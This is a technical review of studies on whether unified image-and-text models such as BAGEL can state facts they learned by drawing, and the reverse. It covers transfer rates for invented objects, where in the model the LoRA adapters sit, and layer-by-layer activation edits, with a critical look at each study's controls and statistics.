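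A subtler worry is that the names or captions contain hints. A language model invented each name together with its fact, so it might have given star-shaped badges a different sort of name from round ones. The model that wrote the captions could see the answer, so the captions might contain hints too. For instance, if captions name both countries on a map, the larger one might tend to come first. A model could miss such patterns at first and then learn them from the practice questions. The check for hints reduces this risk, but a checker that reads one caption at a time would miss a pattern across hundreds of them.

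An ablation on GLM-Omni offers a partial answer. Li, Hong and colleagues repeated the interleaved training with every caption, name and written answer unchanged, but no longer trained the model to produce the pictures in the sequences. The average score fell from 26.9% to 13.7%, slightly below the guessing rate, with most of the loss in colors, shapes and flags. If GLM-Omni had relied on hints in the text or familiarity with the answer format, it should have kept its right answers after this change. The size of the drop is striking because these examples made up only half a percent of GLM-Omni's training mix.

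No such ablation exists for SenseNova-U1, whose gains came almost entirely from textual alignment. A simple control would be to invent more badges in the same way, never show the model pictures of them, and ask about their shapes after the same alignment training. Any score above 20% would have to come from the names. To test whether the captions give away the shapes, one could shuffle the training pictures within a category, so that each caption is paired with a picture of the wrong badge, and score the answers against the original shapes. If SenseNova-U1 still got most of them right, it would be getting the shapes from the captions.

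Until someone runs these controls, the most reasonable reading is that GLM-Omni and probably SenseNova-U1 gained access to some facts from pictures, in two or three categories each. This reading weakens the strongest interpretation of modal aphasia, that current designs cannot put into words what they learned by drawing. It also agrees with Wen and colleagues' finding that practice in describing closely matching portraits improved transfer in vision-language models.

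### Are correctly drawn facts easier to state?

If drawing and answering use the same stored fact, a model should answer questions correctly more often about facts it can draw than about facts it can't. Li, Hong and colleagues checked this by testing separately whether the model could draw each fact in the second half and whether it could answer a question about it. The table shows the results after interleaved alignment, with counts calculated from the published percentages. The last column is an estimate, explained below.

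| Model | Stated, among facts drawn correctly | Stated, among facts drawn wrongly | Gap in points | Gap expected from categories alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 15 of 129 (11.6%) | 21 | 15 |
| GLM-Omni | 25 of 80 (31.3%) | 22 of 95 (23.2%) | 8 | 9 |
| SenseNova-U1 | 44 of 100 (44.0%) | 6 of 75 (8.0%) | 36 | 37 |

The paper concludes that knowledge is often more accessible in text when the model can draw it. But these figures combine all seven categories, and some categories are easier than others both to draw and to answer questions about. SenseNova-U1 nearly always drew badges and maps correctly and usually answered questions about them correctly, but it failed at both tasks for flags. These differences between categories alone produce a gap in the combined figures, even if drawing a badge correctly does not affect whether the model can state its shape.

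The last column uses each category's picture and text scores to estimate how large that gap would be if the two were unrelated within a category. The estimate is rough because the picture scores come from the earlier runs without alignment. Still, it accounts for the whole gap in GLM-Omni and SenseNova-U1 and most of it in BAGEL. The published figures are therefore no evidence that the same fact supports both the drawing and the answer. Comparing drawn and undrawn facts within one category would be a better test, and the researchers already have the data for it.

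After textual alignment alone, GLM-Omni showed the opposite gap, stating 7% of the facts it drew correctly and 18% of those it drew wrongly.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Wang, Zekas and colleagues (2026) also compared the two abilities fact by fact, using more than 31,000 facts about 2,000 photographs. They had models draw a scene from a detailed description and answer questions about the original photograph, then checked whether the drawing and the answers agreed. Good scores on both tasks did not guarantee agreement. The description or the photograph supplied each fact, so the disagreement doesn't come from memory alone.

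### Drawing the jersey, then reading the number

The interleaved models began to get some jersey numbers right when they could draw before answering. GLM-Omni got nine of 25 right, SenseNova-U1 five and BAGEL one. When asked in text for the jersey number of a player called Dulmark, SenseNova-U1 answered 69. When it drew the jersey first, the picture showed the correct number, 31, and the model gave that as its answer.

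ChatGPT-5 could not be given this test with the movie posters. Success on the test doesn't show that the two abilities share the fact, because two separate models could do as well if one passed the picture to the other. Having BAGEL write "strawberries" before it draws has the same limitation.

Drawing first failed surprisingly often. SenseNova-U1 had drawn 88% of the jersey numbers correctly in the picture test, and a large number on a jersey should be easy to read. Yet when it drew first in the text test, it got only 20% of the numbers and none of the book titles right. Stricter scoring may explain some of the missing titles, since only the picture test allowed a few wrong letters. It can't explain the missing numbers, which had to be exact in both tests.

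The picture test may have been too easy because it reused long captions from training. The caption for a badge called Lomarra, for example, mentions a wine-red enamel face, a gold border and a gold design of intersecting lines. A model could learn to draw a triangle for that description without connecting the triangle to the name Lomarra. When the model answers a question, it gets only the name.

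Allen-Zhu and Li found something similar in text. When each person had only one biography, always in the same order, the model tended to link a fact such as the employer to the preceding sentences instead of the person's name. After later training on questions about half the people, it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the rest. With five reworded and reordered biographies per person, it correctly answered 96.6%. The jersey captions vary in setting, but if they keep describing the same jersey, SenseNova-U1 may likewise link the 10 to that description instead of the name. Asking it to draw "Arvenbrock's jersey", with no further description, would show whether it connects the 10 with the name at all.

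## Teaching a new object through one ability only

In *Where a New Concept Must Enter* (August 2026), Qiu, Wu and colleagues taught copies of BAGEL 56 new objects with invented names. Some copies learned by drawing the objects, others by captioning pictures of them. The researchers then tested each copy on the ability it had not practiced. The prompt for drawing was only "a photo of a" followed by the invented name. Some knowledge transferred in both directions, whereas Wang and colleagues saw almost no transfer when they swapped the names of familiar objects in the same model.

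### An armchair called "brindolt"

The objects come from Objaverse, a collection of 3D models. Qiu and colleagues rendered each one from 60 viewpoints for training and 20 others for testing, with random lighting and backgrounds. They gave each object a pronounceable invented name, such as "brindolt", after checking that BAGEL had no particular association with the word before this training. Suppose "brindolt" is the name of an armchair.

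In the drawing version, BAGEL receives a caption containing the name and learns to generate the picture. In the captioning version, it receives the picture and learns to write the text. Both versions train with LoRA for 480 steps. The 56 objects form seven groups of eight, and each copy of the model learns one group.

In the naming test, BAGEL is given a picture of the armchair from a new viewpoint and picks one of four names, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. In the drawing test, BAGEL draws from the bare prompt, and DINOv2, a model that turns pictures into vectors, compares the drawing with reference pictures of 24 objects. The drawing passes if the armchair is the closest match, which happens by chance about 4% of the time.

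### Why train only one side?

Most studies of how understanding and generation affect each other train a model on both at once, with overlapping data. For example, *Cross-Task Generalization Between Understanding and Generation in Unified Vision-Language Models* used pictures of smartwatch faces that showed the time, the weather and the battery level. In one experiment, the captions never mentioned the weather and the questions rarely did, while the drawing prompts mentioned it as often as before. Models trained on both tasks recognized the weather much better than models trained on understanding alone. Training on drawing clearly helped, but the models also learned from the few remaining weather questions, so it is hard to say how much would have transferred from drawing to understanding without them.

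The effect also depends on the amount of data. Qiu and colleagues cite a study in which adding drawing data improved understanding by 5 points when the model had 1 million understanding examples, but by only 0.6 points when it had 4 million. The direction of the effect can also vary with the model's design. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that joint training improved understanding and harmed generation in a model with one shared set of weights, but did the opposite in a design that, like BAGEL's, has separate sets.

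The invented objects remove this overlap. A copy of BAGEL that learned "brindolt" by drawing has never seen an example of naming it, so if it can name the armchair, the knowledge must have come through weights that both abilities use. The experiment therefore measures whether BAGEL can transfer a new concept from one ability to the other, rather than whether a particular mixture of data helps. But BAGEL could already draw and recognize armchairs in general, so only the link between this armchair and its name had to transfer.

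### The transfer rate

The table gives the shares of correct answers and drawings for all 56 objects.

| BAGEL's training | Picks the right name out of four | Draws the right object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.243 | 0.039 |
| Drawing | 0.520 | 0.653 |
| Captioning | 0.989 | 0.360 |

The two tests differ in difficulty, so Qiu and colleagues compare each gain on the untrained side with the gain from training that side directly:

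transfer rate = (A_cross − A_base) / (A_direct − A_base).

A_cross is the accuracy on the untrained side, A_direct is the accuracy on the same side after direct training, and A_base is the accuracy of the original model. A rate of 0 means that no knowledge transferred, and a rate of 1 means that training the other side worked as well as direct training. For the table, the rates are:

- from drawing to naming, (0.520 − 0.243) / (0.989 − 0.243) = 0.37
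- from captioning to drawing, (0.360 − 0.039) / (0.653 − 0.039) = 0.52

Qiu and colleagues report 0.36 and 0.54, probably because they calculated a rate for each group before averaging.

Captioning seems to transfer better, but Qiu and colleagues don't claim that it does. The difference in rate was 0.17, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.40. Captioning came out ahead in only five of the seven groups, and it would lead in five or more 23% of the time if each group were a coin toss. *UMM-JEPA* (2026) reviews earlier controlled studies and finds a clearer asymmetry, in which training on understanding benefits generation but training on generation doesn't consistently benefit understanding. Qiu and colleagues' data are compatible with this asymmetry but too imprecise to establish it.

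The rate also depends on how long the model used for the direct result was trained. After 480 steps, BAGEL was still learning to draw. In a longer run of 960 steps on one group, it drew the right object 92% of the time. Using that score as the direct result would lower the captioning-to-drawing rate to 0.36, the same as in the other direction. This comparison is rough, because longer training on drawing might also improve naming. In another version of the experiment, with 12 objects and 12 sets of reference pictures, BAGEL's rates were 0.54 and 0.92, so the rates mean little outside the test that produced them.

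A drawing of the wrong armchair could also pass the main test, because no two of the 24 reference objects belong to the same category. Qiu and colleagues therefore ran a further test with 24 objects in pairs of the same kind, such as two armchairs. DINOv2 matched each drawing to one object of the pair, and drawings by the captioning-trained copies were matched to the right one 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The copies had learned something about the particular object, but less than the main test suggests.

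The published scores for these pairs also give another estimate of the transfer rates, about 0.40 from drawing to naming and 0.45 from captioning to drawing. The drawing rate here uses 24 reference objects, including the other member of the pair. The two rates are even closer than in the main experiment.

### Choosing a name and producing one

The two directions differ in what BAGEL can do afterward. A copy that learned by drawing can often choose the right name from a list, but it can't produce the name.

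To test production, Qiu and colleagues show BAGEL a picture followed by "This is a" and measure how likely it is to continue with each of the eight names in the group. They do this separately for each name, so BAGEL never sees a list. Some names are likelier than others whatever the picture shows, so the score subtracts this general preference:

score(name) = log p(name | picture) − log p(name).

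BAGEL's answer is the name with the highest score, and random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Qiu and colleagues repeat the test with only the first part of each name. They also check separately whether BAGEL produces the name when asked an open-ended question.

| BAGEL's training | Picks the name out of four | Produces the name | Produces its first part | Volunteers the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
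| None | 0.254 | 0.141 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Drawing | 0.600 | 0.141 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Captioning | 1.000 | 0.938 | 0.922 | 1.000 |

Drawing practice more than doubled BAGEL's score on the four-way test but didn't improve production at all. This is probably because the understanding weights process the words of a drawing prompt, so drawing practice can change how they represent "brindolt". BAGEL can then match the word to a picture of the armchair when the prompt contains both. But its training never required it to produce the word from a picture of the armchair.

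Text-only models behave much the same way. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, trained six models on the invented celebrities from Berglund and colleagues. Some celebrities appeared only with the name first, and the others only with the description first. When asked to name a celebrity from the name-first set given the description, the models scored between 0.3 and 3.9 out of 100. When they could choose from four names, they were right 65% to 78% of the time. This fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that reverse recall works only if training made the model predict the name.

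Captioning fits this pattern less neatly, since BAGEL drew the right object 36% of the time after being trained only to go from the picture to the name. Drawing the object may be easier than producing an unpracticed name, because BAGEL can already draw armchairs and only has to use the name to draw the right one. The understanding weights also process drawing prompts, so what they learn about "brindolt" from captioning can affect a drawing.

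### What a multiple-choice test can hide

Anyone who ran only the four-way test would conclude that BAGEL had partly learned to name the objects by drawing them. Qiu and colleagues also tried methods that directly make a name's internal representation resemble that of the object's pictures. These methods raised the four-way score to about 0.9, but production scores stayed between 0.125 and 0.266.

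Multiple-choice tests have other weaknesses. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model trained to pick the right option without seeing the question did strikingly well on popular benchmarks. That is unlikely to explain BAGEL's 0.600, because its success depended on having practiced the right pairs. When Qiu and colleagues shuffled which name went with which object during drawing practice, the four-way score fell to zero. They describe this as the base level, but guessing would give about 25%. A score of zero would be expected if BAGEL had learned the wrong pairs and therefore avoided the right names.

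Qiu and colleagues say that, across their seven test conditions, BAGEL could produce the name whenever its training included predicting text and never otherwise. This split is clear for the first part of the name but not for the whole name. On whole names, one of the two conditions with text prediction scored only 0.297, against 0.266 for the best condition without it.

These production scores probably come from a single group of eight objects, because the four-way scores match those reported for that group. They are also consistent with a test of 64 pictures, in which the drawing-trained copy got nine right and the captioning-trained copy got 60. Qiu and colleagues first found all their effects on that group of objects, then fixed a list of six comparisons and repeated them on the other six groups. Five of the six effects were smaller there, and two no longer held up. The list didn't include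 production, but even if that difference shrank by a factor of 2.4, the largest reduction among the effects that held up, it would still be about 33 percentage points.

### Attention or feed-forward layers?

Qiu and colleagues also restricted where captioning training could store the new names. They trained some copies of the model with LoRA only in the attention blocks of the understanding weights, where tokens exchange information, and others only in the feed-forward blocks.

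Both kinds of copy picked the right name about 98% to 99% of the time. But the copies trained in the feed-forward blocks drew the right object 33.9% of the time, compared with 7.8% for those trained in the attention blocks, which was only slightly above the untrained model's 3.9%. The feed-forward copies did better in all seven groups. Their lead was 52 points in the first group and averaged 22 points in the other six, with an interval from 14 to 31. The effect is therefore reliable, but the first group alone would overstate its size.

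Feed-forward storage had another apparent advantage in the first group, where limiting drawing practice to the feed-forward blocks of the understanding weights improved the drawings by 15 points. Only two of the six other groups showed an improvement, and the average across the six was 5 points, so Qiu and colleagues withdrew their claim of an advantage.

They suggest that the attention blocks learn a shortcut between the picture and the name. This would explain the poor drawings, because a drawing prompt doesn't include a picture. A change to the feed-forward blocks, by contrast, can alter what BAGEL associates with the word "brindolt" even without a picture. But the shortcut doesn't explain why the attention-trained copy got the first part of the name right 69% of the time and the whole name only 30% of the time, since the picture was available in both tests.

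The finding is consistent with parameter editors such as MEMIT, which also write facts into feed-forward blocks, and with work on LoRA in text-only models. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) found that feed-forward blocks stored facts better than attention blocks in every setting tested. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) found that feed-forward blocks had a small advantage for facts from documents. In those studies, attention blocks did worse on the trained task itself, but in BAGEL they learned naming almost perfectly, so a test of naming alone would not have revealed the problem.

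Training only a name's input vector transfers even less. After captioning training that changed only these vectors, BAGEL picked the right name 97.5% of the time but drew the right object only 5.5% of the time. Earlier work on personalization had the same problem. In *Yo'Chameleon*, Nguyen, Singh and colleagues (2025) represented a user's pet or possession with a few learned vectors in the prompt of a frozen model. Vectors that worked for answering questions produced irrelevant pictures, and vectors that worked for drawing gave poor answers, so the team used separate vectors for the two tasks. An and colleagues also report that training their shared tokens on understanding alone did not enable Show-o to draw the subject.

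### Shared and private weights

BAGEL also uses its understanding weights to process drawing prompts, so Qiu and colleagues call these weights "shared" and the generation weights "private". To test whether knowledge must be in the shared weights to transfer, they moved more and more of the LoRA adapter (the added matrices) to the private weights while keeping its total size at about 81 million parameters. The results below are for one group of eight objects.

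| Share of the adapter in private weights | Captioning practice: names | Captioning practice: draws | Drawing practice: draws | Drawing practice: names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 0.531 | 0.773 | 0.575 |
| 25% | 1.000 | 0.445 | 0.883 | 0.700 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.398 | 0.781 | 0.525 |
| 75% | 1.000 | 0.242 | 0.531 | 0.412 |
| 100% | 0.138 | 0.016 | 0.102 | 0.138 |

After training on captioning, BAGEL named the objects perfectly with only a quarter of the adapter in the shared weights, but it drew them less than half as often as it did with the whole adapter there. Stopping adding capacity once naming was perfect would therefore lose much of the transfer to drawing.

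The adapter's total size was constant, but captioning doesn't use the private weights, so the part of the adapter placed there never changed during training. For captioning, the table therefore compares larger and smaller adapters on the shared weights. It doesn't show that private weights draw knowledge away from shared ones. Qiu and colleagues tested that separately by adding private capacity while keeping the shared part the same size, and accuracy on the untrained side changed by only one point on average.

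With drawing practice, naming rose from 0.575 to 0.700 before it fell, although the paper describes a steady fall in transfer. At 75%, the copies had also learned to draw less well, so there was less knowledge to transfer. The gain in naming stayed a roughly constant fraction of the gain in drawing, between 0.51 and 0.65.

Adapter size also complicates the comparison between attention and feed-forward blocks. Qiu and colleagues say the two had the same budget. But if both adapters had the study's usual rank of 32 (the width of LoRA's small matrices), the feed-forward adapter would have had about 61 million parameters and the attention adapter about 20 million, because the feed-forward matrices are larger. Size probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because an adapter of about 20 million parameters spread over both kinds of block (the 75% row) kept about 44% of the full adapter's gain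 in drawing, while the attention adapter kept about 12%.

BAGEL barely learned to draw the objects when the whole adapter was in the private weights, which receive the name only indirectly, through attention. This result makes it less likely that the jersey numbers BAGEL learned in Li and colleagues' experiment were in its generation weights alone, although Li and colleagues trained the full weights, and for longer. Qiu and colleagues point out that a model with stronger private weights might be able to keep a concept there, where text answers could not use it.

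## At which layer a new concept must be written to serve both abilities

BAGEL has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, and each one updates the hidden state of every word in the prompt. Training on captioning and drawing can change many of these layers at once. In the second half of their study, Qiu and colleagues instead changed the hidden state for an invented name, such as "brindolt", at one layer at a time and then had BAGEL draw the object. A change at layer 7 often worked, while the same kind of change at layer 14 had no effect.

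### The alignment score

BAGEL forms a hidden state when it processes a picture of the armchair called "brindolt". If the name produced a similar state, the later layers might be able to use the name as they would use the picture. The alignment score measures how closely a model's hidden state for the name matches its hidden state for the picture.

For each object k, Qiu and colleagues show BAGEL pictures of it and average the hidden states of the image tokens at a middle layer of the understanding weights. This gives the picture state aₖ. Averaging the states of the name's tokens in a short text gives the name state hₖ. From each they subtract the mean over all K objects, which removes the general difference between text and images:

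ãₖ = aₖ − (1/K) Σⱼ aⱼ and h̃ₖ = hₖ − (1/K) Σⱼ hⱼ.

They then sort all K picture states by their cosine similarity to h̃ₖ. If the object's own picture state comes in place rₖ, the score is

S = (1/K) Σₖ 1/rₖ.

For example, if the names of an armchair and a lamp are each closest to their own picture state, but a teapot's name is closest to the lamp's picture state and second closest to its own, the score for the three objects is (1 + 1 + 1/2)/3 = 0.83. A random order would average 0.61 with three objects and 0.34 with eight, the usual number in these experiments, so even an untrained model should score well above zero.

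The same comparison gives a contrastive training objective, which pulls each name toward its own object's pictures and away from the others':

L = −(1/K) Σₖ ln [ exp(cos(h̃ₖ, ãₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(h̃ₖ, ãⱼ)/τ) ], with τ = 0.07.

Training moves the name states and keeps the picture states fixed. Suppose the armchair's name has a similarity of 0.5 to the armchair's picture state, 0.4 to the lamp's and −0.9 to the teapot's. The armchair ranks first, so this name contributes the maximum of 1 to the score. But the lamp's similarity is close to the armchair's, so the fraction in the logarithm is 0.81 and the loss is 0.21. Training therefore keeps widening the gap between these two similarities. Three equal similarities would give a loss of ln 3, or 1.10.

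### A predictor that does nothing when forced

Qiu and colleagues compared the score with transfer in 36 training setups, which differed in the practiced task, the amount of data, and the size and placement of the adapter. The rank correlation was 0.68, with an interval from 0.37 to 0.88. A value of 1 would mean that both measures ranked the setups identically, and 0 that the rankings were unrelated. The correlation was positive within each of the four families of setups. The highest value, 0.80, came from a family with only four setups, and four randomly ordered points would reach at least 0.80 about one time in six. All 36 setups used BAGEL and the same objects, so they provide little evidence about other models.

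To test whether better alignment causes transfer, the researchers added the alignment objective to a captioning run, but applied it after the model's last layer. The alignment score rose from 0.583 to 1.000, but drawing accuracy fell from 0.562 to 0.492. Across the 36 setups, each 0.10 increase in the score was associated with a 0.26 increase in transfer. At that rate, a rise of 0.42 should have been more than enough for perfect drawing accuracy. The small drop is probably noise, since the researchers don't interpret differences in drawing accuracy below about 0.15.

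In the ordinary runs, practice may have raised both the score and the transfer by changing how the middle layers represent the name. Training at the end of the model can satisfy the objective without that change. It is unclear whether the 1.000 was measured at the usual middle layer or at the end of the model. If the names matched the pictures only at the end, the result is less surprising, because BAGEL's generation weights take in prompt information inside the layers, before that point.

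### Moving the change from layer to layer

Qiu and colleagues then applied the objective at different depths in two ways. In the weight version, they trained LoRA adapters for 480 steps with the objective read at a chosen layer. Deep layers could do badly in this version simply because they are harder to train, so the activation version involves no training. It leaves all weights alone and replaces the name's hidden state at one layer whenever the name appears in a prompt. The new state is

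h′ₖ = h̄ + ‖h̃ₖ‖ · ãₖ / ‖ãₖ‖,

where h̄ is the average name state. Suppose h̄ is (10, 10) and the state for "brindolt" is (13, 14). The name deviates from the average by (3, 4), which has length 5. If the armchair's pictures deviate from the average picture in the direction (1, 0), the new state is (15, 10). The deviation keeps its length and turns to point where the pictures point. Copying the picture state outright would also bring in the general difference between images and text, which disrupts the model.

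After this edit, the alignment loss was close to zero at every depth (0.012 on average, compared with 2.08 for guessing). Differences between layers therefore come from how the rest of the model processes the new state. The table shows how often the edited BAGEL drew the correct object out of 24, across all 56 invented names. The unedited model scored 0.039.

| Entry point | Activation version | Weight version |
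|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 0.323 | – |
| Layer 3 | 0.528 | 0.602 |
| Layer 7 | 0.584 | 0.769 |
| Layer 10 | 0.366 | 0.800 |
| Layer 14 | 0.040 | 0.808 |
| Layer 21 | 0.033 | 0.352 |
| Layer 24 | 0.038 | 0.271 |
| Layer 26 | 0.037 | 0.202 |
| Layer 27 | 0.039 | 0.115 |
| After the last layer | 0.039 | 0.103 |

The activation version worked best at layer 7 and not at all from layer 14 on. Layer 12 was tested in only one group, where it scored 0.164, so the effect fades over a few layers. Edits at layer 0 also did worse. The state there is still little more than the word itself, and the later layers may not be able to use a picture-like state so early. Editing the input vectors, before any layer, had no effect in the one group tested.

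The exact peak is less certain than the drop. The intervals for layer 7 (0.46 to 0.72) and layer 3 (0.33 to 0.72) overlap, and layer 3 did better in the first group of objects. Results also varied widely between objects. With the edit at layer 7, BAGEL drew 17 of the 56 objects correctly every time and never drew 6 of them correctly. On the 24 objects from the test with same-kind pairs, the layer-7 edit reached only 0.323.

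The weight version peaked at layers 10 to 14 and still had some effect at layer 26. Qiu and colleagues conclude that changing what a layer computes roughly doubles the usable depth. However, a training objective measured at layer 14 can also train the adapters in earlier layers, so "layer 14" is the depth at which the name has to match the pictures, and much of the weight change may be in earlier layers. Training adapters in only two or three neighboring layers at a time would show where the weights need to change.

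### Why a late change has no effect

The activation version was bound to fail after the last layer, because the generation weights have no layer left in which to use the changed name. Its failures from layer 14 to layer 26 are more informative, because later layers could still have used the name.

Those failures aren't specific to new objects. In *The Elephant in the Question*, Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro took the hidden states of 12 familiar words, such as "elephant" and "piano", and inserted them in place of "thing" in the prompt "a photo of a thing". BAGEL drew all 12 objects correctly when they inserted the states at layer 2, 4 or 8, but only eight of them at layer 12 and none from layer 16 on. So the first half of BAGEL's layers seems to determine which object it draws, and a change to the word at a later layer comes too late.

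The cutoff varies between models. HunyuanImage-3.0, which has 32 layers, drew all 12 words when the concept was written at layers up to 9, and none from layer 21 onward. SenseNova-U1 drew all 12 as late as layer 24 of 42. Show-o2 drew all 12 even at the last of its 28 layers, so it has no late cutoff. Models that condition a separate generator on the language model's final states, such as those Gao and colleagues edited, may also respond to late changes.

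Qiu and colleagues tried to test more directly whether an edit needs enough layers after it. They kept the edit at layer 7 and skipped other layers. Skipping two layers just after the edit lowered the score from 0.828 to 0.742, and skipping four lowered it to 0.102. But skipping layers also damaged BAGEL's drawings of ordinary prompts. Skipping two layers just before the edit damaged them even more and lowered the score to zero. The researchers therefore don't use this test to explain the effect.

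### Giving a name the wrong object's state

A large enough change to a name might disturb the drawing and produce a few matches by chance. To control for this, Qiu and colleagues gave each name another object's picture state. In the three-object example, the armchair's name would receive the lamp's state, the lamp's name the teapot's, and the teapot's name the armchair's. The changes were almost the same size in both conditions (250.7 compared with 250.4).

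At layer 3 in the first group, BAGEL drew the right object 93.0% of the time with the correct states and never with the swapped ones. The unedited model drew it 3.6% of the time, so the swapped states lowered the score, as one would expect if "brindolt" now produces pictures of the lamp. The drawings therefore depend on which object's state the name receives, not just on the size of the change. Judging the drawings with a different image model, CLIP, gave nearly the same curve over the layers (a correlation of 0.997), so the drop is unlikely to be a quirk of the original judge.

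### The same edit in four models

The activation version needs no training, so Qiu and colleagues could try it on three more models. They used 12 objects for each, so guessing would be right 8.3% of the time. BAGEL's row comes from the main experiment, where guessing is less likely to succeed. The last column shows a check in which the name received the state of a real word, such as "elephant", instead of a picture state.

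| Model | How it reads images | Unedited | Best score, picture state | Real word's state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | Semantic encoder | 0.036 | 0.584 | – |
| Janus-Pro (1.5 billion parameters) | Semantic encoder | 0.052 | 0.583 | 0.625 |
| Lumina-DiMOO | Reconstruction codes | 0.104 | 0.167 | 0.656 |
| Omni-Diffusion | Reconstruction codes | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

A semantic encoder represents a picture mainly by what it shows, so two photographs of armchairs get similar representations even if their colors differ. Reconstruction codes are used to rebuild the picture. Each code represents how a patch looks, so a patch of brown leather may get the same code on an armchair and on a suitcase.

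In Janus-Pro, the edit worked best at layer 2 of 24 and had little effect by the middle of the model. The edit therefore worked in an early window of layers in both models with semantic encoders, but layer 7 is specific to BAGEL. No layer worked in Lumina-DiMOO or Omni-Diffusion. The check with real words shows that the editing method works in these two models, so the problem lies in the picture state.

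Qiu and colleagues infer that an early entry point works only if understanding and generation also represent objects in a common semantic format at that depth. This is plausible, but it rests on four models that also differ in other ways. Lumina-DiMOO and Omni-Diffusion both build on language models that generate by discrete diffusion, filling in masked tokens over many passes, while BAGEL and Janus-Pro generate text one token at a time. This difference separates the successes from the failures just as well as the type of image encoder does. The researchers acknowledge the problem and suggest training one architecture twice, once with each kind of encoder.

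The explanation also does not fully fit how such a model works. To answer questions about pictures, the model must work out from the codes what they depict, so its middle layers should contain some semantic information. Averaging over all the image tokens may lose this information, or the model may gather it in the question tokens instead, so a different method of reading the picture state might succeed where this one failed.

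Earlier controlled work partly disagrees with the semantic reading and suggests that a common format matters more than a semantic one. *Cross-Task Generalization Between Understanding and Generation in Unified Vision-Language Models* started from one language model and varied whether it received images as semantic encoder features or reconstruction codes, and which of the two it generated. Joint training tended to help most when the input and output formats matched, including when both were reconstruction codes. Reversibly scrambling the input format hardly affected models trained only to answer questions, but it weakened the benefit of joint training.

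Janus-Pro doesn't fit that account neatly, because it reads images through a semantic encoder and generates reconstruction codes, yet the edit worked on it. But the two studies measure different things. Models trained jointly on tens of thousands of examples can learn to connect two formats, whereas the activation edit can only use connections that already exist.

*Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) offers some support for semantic codes. Adding semantic supervision to a tokenizer made its reconstructions worse but improved both understanding and generation in the models that used it. The study compared overall performance and didn't test whether a concept learned for one ability transferred to the other.

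### More shared weights, less transfer

If transfer depended simply on how many weights the two abilities share, Janus-Pro should do better than BAGEL. Qiu and colleagues measured sharing by running a training batch for each ability and recording which parameters it used:

overlap = (parameters used by both) / (parameters used by at least one).

The overlap within the transformer was 0.500 in BAGEL and 0.873 in Janus-Pro. A parameter counted only if its part of the model received input and affected the training. Without the input condition, BAGEL's overlap would have been 0.961, because weights that received no input would also have counted. The transfer rates below come from a version of the training experiment with 12 objects.

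| | BAGEL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Weight overlap | 0.500 | 0.873 |
| Transfer from drawing to naming | 0.539 | 0.291 |
| Transfer from captioning to drawing | 0.924 | 0.473 |

A larger overlap doesn't guarantee more transfer. Two models are too few to conclude much else, especially since BAGEL is about nine times larger than the other. The measure also understates how much BAGEL shares for transfer from captioning to drawing. Drawing uses all the understanding weights, and the overlap is only 0.500 because drawing also uses an equally large set of its own weights.

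Kang and colleagues found consistent transfer in fully shared models, which also had a single visual encoder. Janus-Pro has two, so its modest rates don't contradict that finding.

*Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* made a cleaner comparison of ways to share weights by starting each model from the same small language model. When trained on both understanding and generation, a model with one set of weights for everything scored 51.0 on GenEval2, a test of following image prompts. A model that used separate weights only for the images it was generating, much as BAGEL does, scored 64.0 and did at least as well on understanding. The second model also spent an extra part of its training on reconstructing images, so the separate weights may not explain the whole difference. The study measured general abilities and didn't test whether individual facts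 transfer.

### Using the middle layers to teach a new object

The weight version at layer 14 can also serve as a practical injection method. Qiu and colleagues first run eight pictures of each object through BAGEL and store the average state at that layer. Then, without any training on captioning or image generation, they adjust the adapters so that each name's state moves toward the stored state for its object. Each training step uses one short prompt per name, about 80 tokens in total for eight objects.

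After 480 steps, BAGEL picked the right name out of four 89.8% of the time and drew the right object 80.8% of the time. After about the same duration of drawing practice, the figures were 52.0% and 65.3%. The advantage in picking names appeared in all seven groups. The advantage in drawing is less certain, because its interval in the six groups reserved for confirmation includes zero, running from −0.04 to 0.29. On pairs of objects of the same kind, BAGEL's drawings matched the right object 88% of the time with the method and 76% after drawing practice, so the method taught BAGEL more than the general category.

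After this method, as after drawing practice, BAGEL can choose the name from a list but not produce it. The method's main advantage is that it does little harm to BAGEL's general drawing ability. The researchers measured this by generating two pictures for each of the 553 prompts in GenEval, none of which contain an invented name. All the results come from the first group of eight objects.

| Training | Total steps | Steps with drawing practice | Draws the new object | General image score |
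|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.036 | 0.681 |
| Alignment at layer 14 | 480 | 0 | 0.930 | 0.680 |
| Captioning, then drawing | 1,760 | 160 | 0.891 | 0.680 |
| Alignment and drawing | 480 | 480 | 0.953 | 0.638 |
| Captioning and drawing together | 640 | 640 | 0.820 | 0.692 |
| Drawing | 960 | 960 | 0.922 | 0.401 |

Alignment at layer 14 lowered the general score by 0.1% of its original value, while drawing practice lowered it by 41%. Most of that loss was on prompts with several objects. After drawing practice on pictures of single objects, BAGEL's score fell by 48.5 points on prompts asking for two objects and 15 points on prompts asking for one.

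The 0.1% is too small to measure reliably with about 1,100 pictures, and a loss of a point or two could go unnoticed. The 41% is a real loss, but it doesn't show that training on drawing is harmful in itself, as Qiu and colleagues suggest. The model trained on captioning and drawing together had 640 steps of drawing and scored slightly higher than the original. The 41% loss came from 960 steps of training on only eight isolated objects. The comparison doesn't include mixing in ordinary pictures, a common remedy.

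An engineer who wants BAGEL to both name and draw a new object may do better to train it on captioning and then briefly on drawing. This combination reduced general ability no more than the alignment method did, and BAGEL drew the objects almost as well. The study doesn't report whether BAGEL could still produce the names afterward, but the captioning training had taught it to do so.

### From new objects to changed facts

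Most of these results come from BAGEL alone, including the 36 setups, the weight version, and the injection method and its cost. Only the activation edit was successfully replicated in another model, Janus-Pro. Qiu and colleagues taught eight objects at a time in the main experiments, so they don't know how the method would perform with hundreds. No people judged the drawings.

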